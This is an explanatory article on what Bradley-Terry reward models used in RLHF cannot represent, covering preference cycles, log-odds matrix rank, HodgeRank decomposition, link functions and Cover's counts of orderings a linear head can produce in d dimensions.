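# What Bradley-Terry reward models cannot represent: embedding dimension, cycles and context

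## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score that should reflect how much people prefer that response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses to prompts and learns to write ones that the reward model scores highly. To train the reward model, people compare responses two at a time, and it learns scores that account for their choices.

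Reward models usually turn comparisons into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes the probability that someone prefers response A to response B depends only on A's score minus B's. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the Bradley-Terry reward model as the default kind, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes it as the standard method. Some patterns of human preference do not fit a model of this form, for more than one reason.

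### From a choice to a probability

Each record in the training data holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that a person chose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The reward-model dataset covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there is often no single right label, and a model of such data has to predict a probability.

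In one comparison, the prompt x asks why the sky is blue. Response A is short and clear, response B is correct but rambling, and the labeler chooses A.

The reward model is a language model with a new last layer. It processes the prompt followed by response A one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each token it computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The standard recipe uses only the list at the final token, called the embedding. The embedding, $h(x, A)$, is a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the embedding dimension. No one assigns a meaning to the individual coordinates in advance. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives $d$ as 2,048 for Google's small model Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

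The new layer, the linear head, has one weight for each coordinate. It multiplies, adds up, and returns the score:

$$r(x, A) = w \cdot h(x, A) = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d$$

The weights $w$ are the same for every prompt and response. The network processes the prompt with response A and the prompt with response B in separate passes, and the same head computes both scores. So A's score cannot depend on which response it is compared with.

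Only at the last step do the two responses meet. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the difference between their scores through the logistic function $\sigma$, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4, the gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would also give 73%, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps. The data therefore identify the scores only up to an additive constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's team set the constant by shifting the scores so that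 the responses written by labelers averaged zero. Rescaling the scores does change the predictions; doubling them all would turn the 73% into 88%.

With a linear head, the prediction also has a geometric interpretation, which Luo and colleagues use. The head adds only a single direction, $w$, in $d$-dimensional space to the network. The gap $w \cdot h(x,A) - w \cdot h(x,B)$ equals $w \cdot (h(x,A) - h(x,B))$, so the model favours A whenever the vector from B's embedding to A's makes an angle of less than 90° with $w$.

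### The training loss

Training compares the predicted probability with the choice that the labeler made. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big)$$

In the example the loss is 0.31, since the labeler agreed with the model. If the labeler had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31. An optimiser then adjusts $w$, and normally the underlying network too, to reduce the average loss over the dataset. More surprising choices lead to larger adjustments, so a choice to which the model already gave 99% probability moves the weights very little.

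When labelers disagree about a pair, the average loss on that pair is lowest at the score gap where the predicted share of choices matches the observed share. If 73 labelers in 100 choose A and 27 choose B, that gap is almost exactly 1 in A's favour. A very large gap would add a large loss for each of the 27 choices of B, and a gap of zero would predict an even split. For a single pair, the model can always reach the best gap if the two embeddings differ and the weights are free to move. Under those conditions, it can fail to match the observed shares only when the same scores and weights have to fit many pairs at once.

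A reward model has to compute scores from features of the responses, because it has too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks whole language models. There, 130 models had played more than 1.7 million matches, over 26,000 each on average, which is enough to estimate a separate score for every model. In typical reward-model data, each response is compared with only one other, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. (InstructGPT's rankings were richer, comparing each response with three to eight others.) A new response has no comparisons at all. Sun and colleagues trace the solution to Springall, who in 1973 computed each player's score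 as a weighted sum of known features. Fitting the model then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature lists. A reward model does the same, with the embedding as the feature list. Some developers replace the linear head with a small neural network, but the score still depends only on the embedding.

### Chess players and annotators

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked out in the late 1920s how to rate chess players from an incomplete set of games. He gave each player a positive "playing strength" $\pi$ and set the probability that A beats B at $\pi_A / (\pi_A + \pi_B)$. Taking the score to be the logarithm of the strength turns this into the logistic formula above. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In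 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not change when other options are added or removed, so some authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The Elo ratings used in modern chess are closely related to this model.

The randomness in the formula has a fairly clear meaning in chess, where a strong player has bad days, but a less clear one for annotators. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every response has one true utility. Each annotator perceives it with a personal error and picks whichever response looks better. The difference between the errors on two responses follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution instead gives a rival model that dates back to Louis Thurstone in 1927, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally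 well. The exact shape of the curve therefore matters little, but both models also make the much stronger assumption that each response has a single utility.

### The log-odds matrix

Most of the theory about what reward models can represent uses log-odds instead of probabilities. If people prefer A to B with probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A preference of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1 and log-odds of about 1. Even odds give log-odds of 0, and a preference for B gives a negative number. Converting a probability to log-odds undoes the logistic function, so under Bradley-Terry the log-odds of A over B are A's score minus B's.

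Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds matrix has a row and a column for each response, and each entry is the log-odds that people prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The entries below the diagonal mirror those above it with the sign reversed, because the probability of preferring B to A is one minus the probability of preferring A to B. Every log-odds matrix is skew-symmetric in this way, whether or not its entries come from scores.

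The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. In the table, C's row is twice B's row minus A's row, and A's and B's rows are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. A thousand responses with differing scores would also give a rank of 2, because the row for a response with score $r$ is $r$ times a row of ones minus the row of all the scores. Low rank matters because short vectors, one for each response, can rebuild the matrix. The embedding dimension $d$ is a property of the network, not of this matrix, so a reward model with $d = 4{,}096$ still produces a log-odds matrix of rank at most 2.

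Preferences are transitive if, whenever people prefer one response to a second and the second to a third, they also prefer the first to the third. In the table, they prefer A to B and B to C, both at 73%, and A to C at 88%. A cycle, or intransitive preference, violates this rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the simplest example, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. That probability corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 0.69, so the log-odds matrix is as follows.

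| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| **B** | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| **C** | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

Three equal groups of annotators who rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B together produce exactly these numbers, even though each group is consistent. The matrix is skew-symmetric and again has rank 2 (its three rows add up to zero), so a cycle can't be distinguished from an ordering by rank alone.

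Sometimes only the winner of each pair matters, not the margin. The winners can then be recorded as a tournament, which Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021), in *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, define as a network with one arrow between every two items. They construct it from a skew-symmetric matrix by drawing an arrow from the row's item to the column's item wherever the entry is positive. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same tournament as scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, although people are close to indifferent in the second case. Three responses have eight possible tournaments, of which six are orderings and two are cycles, one in each direction.

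### What happens to the score

Developers then use the trained reward model to train the policy, the language model that users will interact with. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model gives it a single score, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This stage involves no pairwise comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a simpler use, rejection sampling, in which developers generate many responses and fine-tune the model on those that score best. Recent recipes rely heavily on programs that check answers in mathematics, but they also still use preference-based reward models, for instance in the last stage of training for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

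### Three questions about limits

Such a score could fail to represent people's preferences in three ways, and each raises a separate question.

Even if a reward model could give every response any score at all, one score per response could not represent every set of preference probabilities. Fang and colleagues point out that the preference probabilities among $n$ responses contain $n(n-1)/2$ free numbers, while a set of scores supplies $n-1$. For nine responses, that is 36 against 8, regardless of the embedding dimension.

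Suppose people's preferences come from a set of scores, so they contain no cycles. A linear head must still reproduce those scores, or at least the order of the responses, by taking a weighted sum of each response's $d$ embedding coordinates, with the same weights for every response. Whether it can do so depends on $d$ and on the positions of the embeddings.

Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score, even when people can easily tell them apart. This is true for any head, linear or not, because the embedding is its only input.

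## What one score per response can and cannot express

Most patterns of preference don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, even if the network can give each response any score. For some of these patterns, scores can rank the responses correctly, but the predicted preference percentages will be wrong. For others, no ranking agrees with all the preferences.

### The form of a Bradley-Terry table

Write the scores of $n$ responses as a column $r$, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of $n$ ones. Every Bradley-Terry log-odds matrix then has the form

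$$A = r\mathbf{1}^\top - \mathbf{1}r^\top, \qquad A_{ij} = r_i - r_j$$

where the superscript $\top$ turns a column into a row. This form keeps the rank at 2 or below. As Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out, 2 is also the lowest rank that a nonzero skew-symmetric matrix can have, since such ranks are always even.

A three-way cycle also has rank 2. Any skew-symmetric matrix of rank 2 equals $uv^\top - vu^\top$ for some columns $u$ and $v$. In a Bradley-Terry table, one of these columns can be all ones, but in the cycle with three probabilities of 2/3, neither can.

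For ten responses, a general table has 45 free numbers and the scores supply only nine, which fix the other 36 entries.

A wider embedding doesn't raise that limit of nine. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) considers the obvious extension of Elo ratings, which predict games by the same formula. The extension gives each player a vector of ratings and compares the players' weighted sums. Because a weighted sum is a single number, this is still the ordinary Elo model. The same restriction applies to a reward model with 4,096 coordinates, or four million, and to one with a deep network in place of the linear head. Escaping it takes a model that combines the two responses before reducing either to one number, such as the vector-valued model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

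### The cycle-sum test

There is an exact test for whether scores can reproduce a full table, provided no probability in it is 0 or 1. Take three responses and add up the log-odds around the loop: A over B, B over C, then C over A. If the log-odds come from scores, this cycle sum is

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

The converse also holds. Suppose the cycle sum is zero for every three responses in the table. Pick any response, call it Z, and let each response's score be its log-odds over Z, so that $r_i = A_{iZ}$. For any two responses $i$ and $j$, the loop through Z gives

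$$A_{ij} + A_{jZ} + A_{Zi} = 0$$

Since $A_{Zi} = -A_{iZ}$, this rearranges to $A_{ij} = A_{iZ} - A_{jZ} = r_i - r_j$, so the scores reproduce every entry exactly. The argument uses only the loops that pass through Z. Ten responses give 36 such loops, one for each entry that the scores can't set freely.

Jiang and colleagues compare the condition to currency trading. If no round trip, such as pounds to euros to dollars and back to pounds, ever makes a profit or a loss, then every currency has a single underlying value and each exchange rate is a ratio of two values. Scores correspond to the logarithms of those values, and a nonzero cycle sum corresponds to an arbitrage opportunity.

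The triangle test works only when every pair of items has been compared. If some comparisons are missing, longer loops need checking too. Jiang and colleagues give an incomplete set of comparisons among six items in which every triangle sums to zero but the loop through all six does not. In typical reward-model data, each response is compared with only one other, so there are no loops. Such data alone can't disprove the assumption that each response has one score, even if that assumption describes the labellers badly.

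### Wrong percentages and wrong orders

From here on, "A beats B" means that more than half of people prefer A to B. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, so each preference has odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds add under Bradley-Terry, so odds multiply, and the odds of A over C have to be 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If only 90% of people prefer A to C, no scores can match all three percentages. But any scores that rank A above B and B above C still correctly predict which response beats the other in each pair.

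How much this sort of failure matters depends on how the scores are used. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, because the policy drifts further for a larger gain in score.

Some conditions are weaker than exact agreement with Bradley-Terry but still rule out cycles. The most common in the statistical literature is strong stochastic transitivity. As Fang and colleagues define it, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. A weaker condition, transitive majorities, requires only that A beat C. The table below applies each condition to the same example.

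| Condition | Share preferring A to C, if A beats B and B beats C at 90% each | What one score per response can match |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 98.8% | the order and the percentages |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 90% | the order, and sometimes the percentages if another curve replaces the logistic |
| Transitive majorities | above 50% | the order |
| None, so cycles can occur | any figure | not even the order, if the figure is below 50% |

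Every table that meets one condition also meets those below it. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that the strongly transitive class is considerably wider than classical score models such as Bradley-Terry, and contains tables that those models fit poorly. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) drops transitivity altogether and assumes only that a low-rank table approximates the probabilities.

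### When some score reproduces the majorities

For the order alone, there is a theorem as exact as the cycle-sum test. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say that a reward captures a set of preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward. They ask nothing about how much higher. Assuming that no pair is tied, they prove that such a reward exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. (They call it a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century theorist of voting.)

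One half of the proof shows that a single score per response cannot represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

For the other half, suppose there is no cycle. Then some response is unbeaten. If every response were beaten, we could start at any response, move to one that beats it, and keep going. Because the list is finite, we would eventually return to a response we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We can give the unbeaten response the highest reward, set it aside, and repeat with the rest until every response has a reward.

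Liu and colleagues also show that checking triples is enough to tell whether any cycle exists. Take a cycle of four or more responses in which A beats B and B beats C, and compare A with C. If C beats A, those three already form a cycle. If A beats C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this always ends in a cycle of three. The argument assumes there are no ties. If both pairs of opposite responses in a four-way cycle are tied, it contains no three-way cycle. Ties can't occur when an odd number of labelers each choose one response from every pair.

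The definition is as weak as it could reasonably be, which makes the negative half of the theorem stronger and the positive half weaker. When majorities form a cycle, every rule that ranks responses by one number gets at least one pair wrong, even if the rule is unrelated to Bradley-Terry. Liu and colleagues describe preferences without cycles as ones that a reward model can represent, but the theorem guarantees only that some reward picks the majority's choice in every pair. The percentages may still be far off, and Bradley-Terry training may produce a different reward. Liu and colleagues also claim that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, but this depends on assumptions about how annotators' rankings vary.

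Balduzzi and colleagues report a cycle among Go programs. A version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that relied on its value network beat a version that relied on its policy network in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat the rival program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games. Any ranking must get at least one of these three match-ups wrong. Elo ratings fitted to these programs and five others got two wrong, making the policy-network version a 59% favourite over the value-network version, and the value-network version a 58% favourite over Zen.

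### The score part and the cyclic part

Any log-odds table, transitive or not, splits into a part that scores can express and a part that they can't. Jiang and colleagues introduced the method for splitting it, now usually called HodgeRank, to rank items such as films from incomplete ratings. The method finds the scores whose differences match the table with the smallest sum of squared errors. Subtracting those differences from the table leaves the cyclic part, in which each response's entries against the others sum to zero.

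For a full table with equal weight on every pair, Balduzzi and colleagues give simple formulas for both parts. A response's score is the average of its row, including the zero on the diagonal. The cyclic part of an entry is the total of the cycle sums over all the three-way loops that contain that pair, divided by $n$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} A_{ik}, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\left(A_{ij} + A_{jk} + A_{ki}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}$$

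Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for A over C. People then prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, and split evenly between A and C. The cycle sum is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 rather than 0, so no scores fit exactly. The row averages give A a score of 2/3 and B and C a score of −1/3 each.

| Pair | Log-odds in the table | Score part | Cyclic part | Actual share | Share predicted from the scores |
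|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| C over A | 0 | −1 | 1 | 50% | 27% |

The scores tie B with C, although people prefer B nearly three times out of four. They also make A a clear favourite over C, when people are indifferent between the two. Each prediction is off by exactly 1 in log-odds, a third of the cycle sum. Reward-model training minimises cross-entropy rather than squared error, but with equal data on each pair it does little better here. Its best-fitting scores predict that people prefer B to C only about 53% of the time.

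The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total. In the example, the squared log-odds sum to 5, with 2 from the score part and 3 from the cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to judge how reliable the ranking is. If it is small, the scores explain nearly everything in the table.

However, a large cyclic part doesn't imply a cycle of majorities. In this example, A beats B, B beats C and A ties with C, so no majority contradicts the order A, B, C. The earlier example, with 90% on all three pairs, has a cycle sum of 2.2, yet its majorities all agree on one order. The cyclic part measures every departure from additive log-odds, including some that change the percentages without creating a cycle of majorities.

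The location of the cyclic part in the table also matters. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose majority preferences are cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while almost everyone prefers anything in the second group to anything in the first. Scores would then separate the two groups reliably but be a poor guide to the order within each. For incomplete tables, their method also divides the cyclic part into inconsistencies within triangles and those that appear only around longer loops.

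### Transitive without being additive

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, argue that many real games are transitive but not additive. The players in such a game have a clear order, but the log-odds of A beating C do not always equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. They also show that fitting one score per player to such a game can reverse part of the order.

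Their example has three players. With figures of the kind they describe, A beats B at 55% and C at 55%, while B beats C at 95%, so the correct order is A, B, C. Balduzzi and colleagues show that when the Elo fit is at its best, each player's predicted average win rate equals the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the fitted scores rank players by their actual average win rates. These are 70% for B, 55% for A and 25% for C. The fit therefore places B above A and wrongly predicts that B will usually beat A. By the theorem of Liu and colleagues, a score with the right order exists, but minimising the usual loss doesn't find it.

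Given a full table with equal weight on every pair, Bradley-Terry fitting can't get the order wrong under strong stochastic transitivity. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that the order by average wins then agrees with the underlying order. The example violates this condition because A beats C at only 55%, although A beats B and B beats C at 95%. Bradley-Terry fitting can therefore miss a correct order when a table is transitive but not strongly so.

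Bertrand and colleagues offer a plausible reason why games would look like this. They give each player a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$, and set the log-odds of $i$ over $j$ at

$$v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)$$

With every consistency equal to 1, this model is Bradley-Terry. As long as the consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, so no cycles arise. But if A, B and C have strengths 2, 1 and 0, and B has a consistency of 3 while the others have 1, the log-odds are 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C, and only 2 for A over C. The last figure is lower because A and C are both erratic, which makes upsets between them more common.

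Bertrand and colleagues fitted this model to over 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess site Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of the strategy game StarCraft II. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive, even with a threshold of 200 meetings. The chess result doesn't rule out cycles, though. They prove that a single strength-and-consistency component is, apart from borderline cases, either fully transitive or fully cyclic, so the fit can show which type dominates but not whether a smaller amount of the other remains. Games between players also don't show how annotators compare responses.

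### What a different curve repairs

If log-odds don't add, one remedy is to replace the logistic function with another increasing curve, which statisticians call a link function. This works for some tables. Suppose every labeler clearly prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but clicks the wrong button one time in ten. All three percentages are then 90%. A curve that levels off at 90% can match them as closely as we like, but the logistic curve can't.

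Other tables defeat every curve, even some that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Take four responses with these shares:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A preferred to** | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| **B preferred to** | | 60% | 90% |
| **C preferred to** | | | 60% |

People prefer A to B more often than C to D. If the preference rate is an increasing function of the score gap, the gap from A to B must be larger than the gap from C to D. Adding the gap from B to C to both makes the gap from A to C larger than the gap from B to D, so A should beat C at least as often as B beats D. But A beats C only 80% of the time, while B beats D 90% of the time. No scores can fit all these preferences, whichever increasing function is used.

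Another remedy aims only to get the order right. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) pass each pair's win rate minus loss rate through a steep S-shaped function, which compresses large and small margins to nearly the same size. They then fit Elo ratings and reverse the transformation. They prove that with enough compression the fitted ratings preserve the order of any transitive game without ties. In the example where Elo placed B above A, the margins of 10 and 90 percentage points become almost equal, so B's large win over C no longer outweighs A's two narrow ones. However, the method needs an estimated probability for every pair, and a typical reward-model dataset covers only a small fraction of pairs, with one label each.

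Such a transformation cannot remove a cycle. Vadori and Savani require the function to keep positive margins positive and negative ones negative, so the winner of each pair stays the same. Changing the link function doesn't let scores represent a cycle either. Any increasing curve that gives 50% at a gap of zero makes the higher-scoring response the favourite, so a cycle would require each response to score higher than the next, all the way back to the first, which is impossible.

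## How many orderings a linear head can produce from d dimensions

Even when the majorities form no cycle, a linear head can order the responses correctly only if some weighted sum of the embedding's $d$ coordinates does. If we fix the embeddings of $n$ responses to one prompt and vary only the weights $w$, we may not be able to produce all $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ possible orders.

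### When every order is reachable

Suppose the responses have embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and we want them to have scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Only the gaps between scores matter, so $w$ has to satisfy

$$w \cdot (h_i - h_1) = r_i - r_1 \qquad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, n$$

These are $n-1$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. If the $n-1$ difference vectors are linearly independent, the equations have a solution for any scores we choose. Embeddings with this property are called affinely independent. Three points are affinely independent if they don't lie on one line, and four if they don't lie in one plane. At most $d$ vectors can be linearly independent in $d$ dimensions, so affine independence requires $n \le d+1$. When the embeddings are affinely independent, the head can produce every ordering and every set of score gaps, and therefore every Bradley-Terry table.

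With $d = 4{,}096$, up to 4,097 responses to a single prompt can have affinely independent embeddings. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine responses per prompt, so a linear head could produce any ordering of them unless their embeddings happened to be affinely dependent.

If the embeddings $h_i$ are affinely dependent, there is at least one ordering of the responses that a linear head cannot produce. Affine dependence means that some numbers $c_i$, not all zero, satisfy $\sum c_i = 0$ and $\sum c_i h_i = 0$. Taking the dot product with $w$ gives $\sum c_i r_i = 0$ for every $w$. If we move the negative terms to the other side and rescale, a weighted average of the scores in one group of responses equals a weighted average of the scores in another, so no $w$ can score every response in the first group above every response in the second.

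### A response between two others

Take three answers to the same question, with 50, 200 and 800 words, and suppose the embedding puts the 200-word answer on the line segment between the other two:

$$h_{200} = 0.8\,h_{50} + 0.2\,h_{800}$$

If the medium answer's embedding is 0.8 times the short answer's plus 0.2 times the long answer's, a linear head always gives it the same weighted average of their scores. The head can favour short answers or long ones, but it can't put the medium answer first or last, even though a preference for medium length contains no cycle.

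With more responses, the segment becomes a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A response strictly inside the hull of the others has a score that is a weighted average of theirs, so it never ranks first or last. A response at a corner of the hull ranks first for some $w$. A developer who samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore never keep an interior response, whichever linear head they use.

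Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, study systems that rank items for users, where the user's vector corresponds to $w$. They give an example with four points in the plane: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, ½). The fourth point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no $w$ ranks it first or last. It can come second, as when $w = (0, 1)$ gives the points scores of 0, 0, 1 and ½. Of the 24 conceivable orders, the 12 that put the fourth point first or last are therefore impossible, and each of the other 12 is possible for some $w$.

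Orders can also be missing when every response is at a corner. Suppose the embedding adds one vector for length and another for tone, so that the four combinations of short or long with formal or casual form a parallelogram. Any $w$ then gives length the same effect in both tones, so the head can't favour short answers when the tone is casual and long ones when it is formal. It can produce only 8 of the 24 orders.

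### Cover's count

For points in general position, which rules out coincidences like that parallelogram, the number of reachable orders doesn't depend on where the points are. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) derives the exact number.

Each weight vector $w$ is a point in $d$-dimensional space. The weight vectors that give responses $i$ and $j$ equal scores form a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to $h_i - h_j$. Response $i$ scores higher on one side of it and $j$ on the other. The hyperplanes for all the pairs divide the space into regions, and two weight vectors give the same order exactly when they lie in the same region. *Ordering points by linear functionals* uses this fact to bound the number of orders for any arrangement of points.

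Counting orders therefore means counting regions. With $Q(n, d)$ for the number of orders of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, Cover's recurrence is

$$Q(n+1, d) = Q(n, d) + n\,Q(n, d-1)$$

starting from $Q(2, d) = 2$ and $Q(n, 1) = 2$. To see where it comes from, add a new response to the $n$ old ones. It brings $n$ new hyperplanes, one for its tie with each old response. Inside one of these hyperplanes the weights have only $d-1$ dimensions left, and the old responses can take $Q(n, d-1)$ different orders there. Each of those orders marks an old region that the new hyperplane cuts in two, so each adds one region. Two new hyperplanes meet only where the new response ties with two old ones. Those two then tie with each other as well, so the meeting point lies on the border of the old regions and creates no further pieces.

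In two dimensions, the recurrence gives 6 orders for three responses, 12 for four and 20 for five. In general it gives $n(n-1)$ orders for $n$ responses, so ten responses have 90 reachable orders. In three dimensions, ten responses have $1{,}094 + 9 \times 72 = 1{,}742$ reachable orders, where 1,094 is the number for nine responses in three dimensions and 72 is the number for nine in two.

| Dimensions | Reachable orders of ten responses | Share of all 3,628,800 |
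|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 557,640 | 15% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Entry A087644 in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists half of each of these counts, because orders come in pairs: reversing the sign of $w$ reverses the order. Entry A087645 gives a formula for three dimensions, $(3n^4 - 10n^3 + 9n^2 - 2n + 24)/12$, which also comes to 1,742 for ten points.

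The row for eight dimensions is easy to explain when one of the ten responses lies inside the convex hull of the other nine. That response can't rank first or last, which rules out a fifth of the orderings. All the other orderings are reachable.

These shares would equal the chance that a linear head can reproduce a person's order only if people's orders were random with respect to the embedding. If the embedding has a coordinate for accuracy, for example, a linear head can order responses by accuracy even at $d = 1$.

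### Ranking by distance, and top-K lists

Ranking responses by how close they are to a reference point, which we can think of as the ideal response, gives more orders from the same points than a linear score does. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) use this rule in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*. The recurrence is the same, but it starts from $Q(n, 0) = 1$. Ten responses on a line have 46 orders instead of 2, and ten in the plane have 916 instead of 90. The 200-word answer can now come first, because the reference point can be placed exactly on it, but it still can't come last.

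Ranking responses by closeness to a reference point $c$ can produce more orderings than a linear head on $d$ coordinates because it in effect adds one coordinate. The squared distance from $h$ to $c$ is $\|h\|^2 - 2c \cdot h + \|c\|^2$, and the last term is the same for every response. Ranking by closeness is therefore the same as using a linear head on $d+1$ coordinates, where the extra coordinate is $\|h\|^2$ and its weight is fixed.

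When $n$ is large and $d$ is fixed, Jamieson and Nowak's count grows like $n^{2d}/(2^d d!)$. They treat this slow growth as an advantage. Separating $n!$ orders takes at least $\log_2 n!$ yes-or-no answers, which is 22 comparisons for ten responses, while 1,742 orders might take as few as 11. They show that if every reachable ranking is equally likely, an algorithm that chooses its comparisons well needs only about $d \log n$ of them on average. An algorithm that chooses them at random needs nearly all the pairs. A small $d$ makes an order easier to learn, as long as that order is reachable.

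Often only the top $K$ items matter. Without any restriction, $n$ items have roughly $n^K$ possible ordered top-$K$ lists. Ohsaka and Togashi prove that a dot-product model can produce at most $n^{\min(K, 2d)}$ of them. Some arrangements of the items come close to this bound, so for fixed $d$ the maximum is $n^{\Theta(\min(K, d))}$, where $\Theta$ means that the exponent is within a constant factor of $\min(K, d)$. Once $K is much larger than $d$, lengthening the list hardly increases the number of possibilities. Even two dimensions can be enough to let every response rank first for some $w$, as happens when the embeddings lie on a circle.

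### One head for many prompts

So far $w$ has had to order the responses to one prompt, but a reward model uses the same $w$ for every prompt. For each comparison in the training data, let

$$z = h(x, \text{chosen}) - h(x, \text{rejected})$$

A linear head can agree with every label exactly when some $w$ makes $w \cdot z$ positive for every $z$, which means that all the $z$ vectors lie on the same side of a hyperplane through the origin.

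A linear head may be unable to fit even two comparisons. Suppose one prompt asks for a brief answer and another for a detailed one, and people prefer the answer with the requested length. If the embedding represents length the same way for both prompts, the two $z$ vectors may point in opposite directions, and then no $w$ fits both. Increasing $d$ helps only if the added coordinates represent something relevant, such as whether the answer has the requested length.

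Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem, from 1965, gives the number of sets of choices that a head can fit when no such coincidences occur. Take $N$ comparisons whose difference vectors are in general position, so that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. The labelers could make $2^N$ different sets of choices. The number that some $w$ fits is

$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

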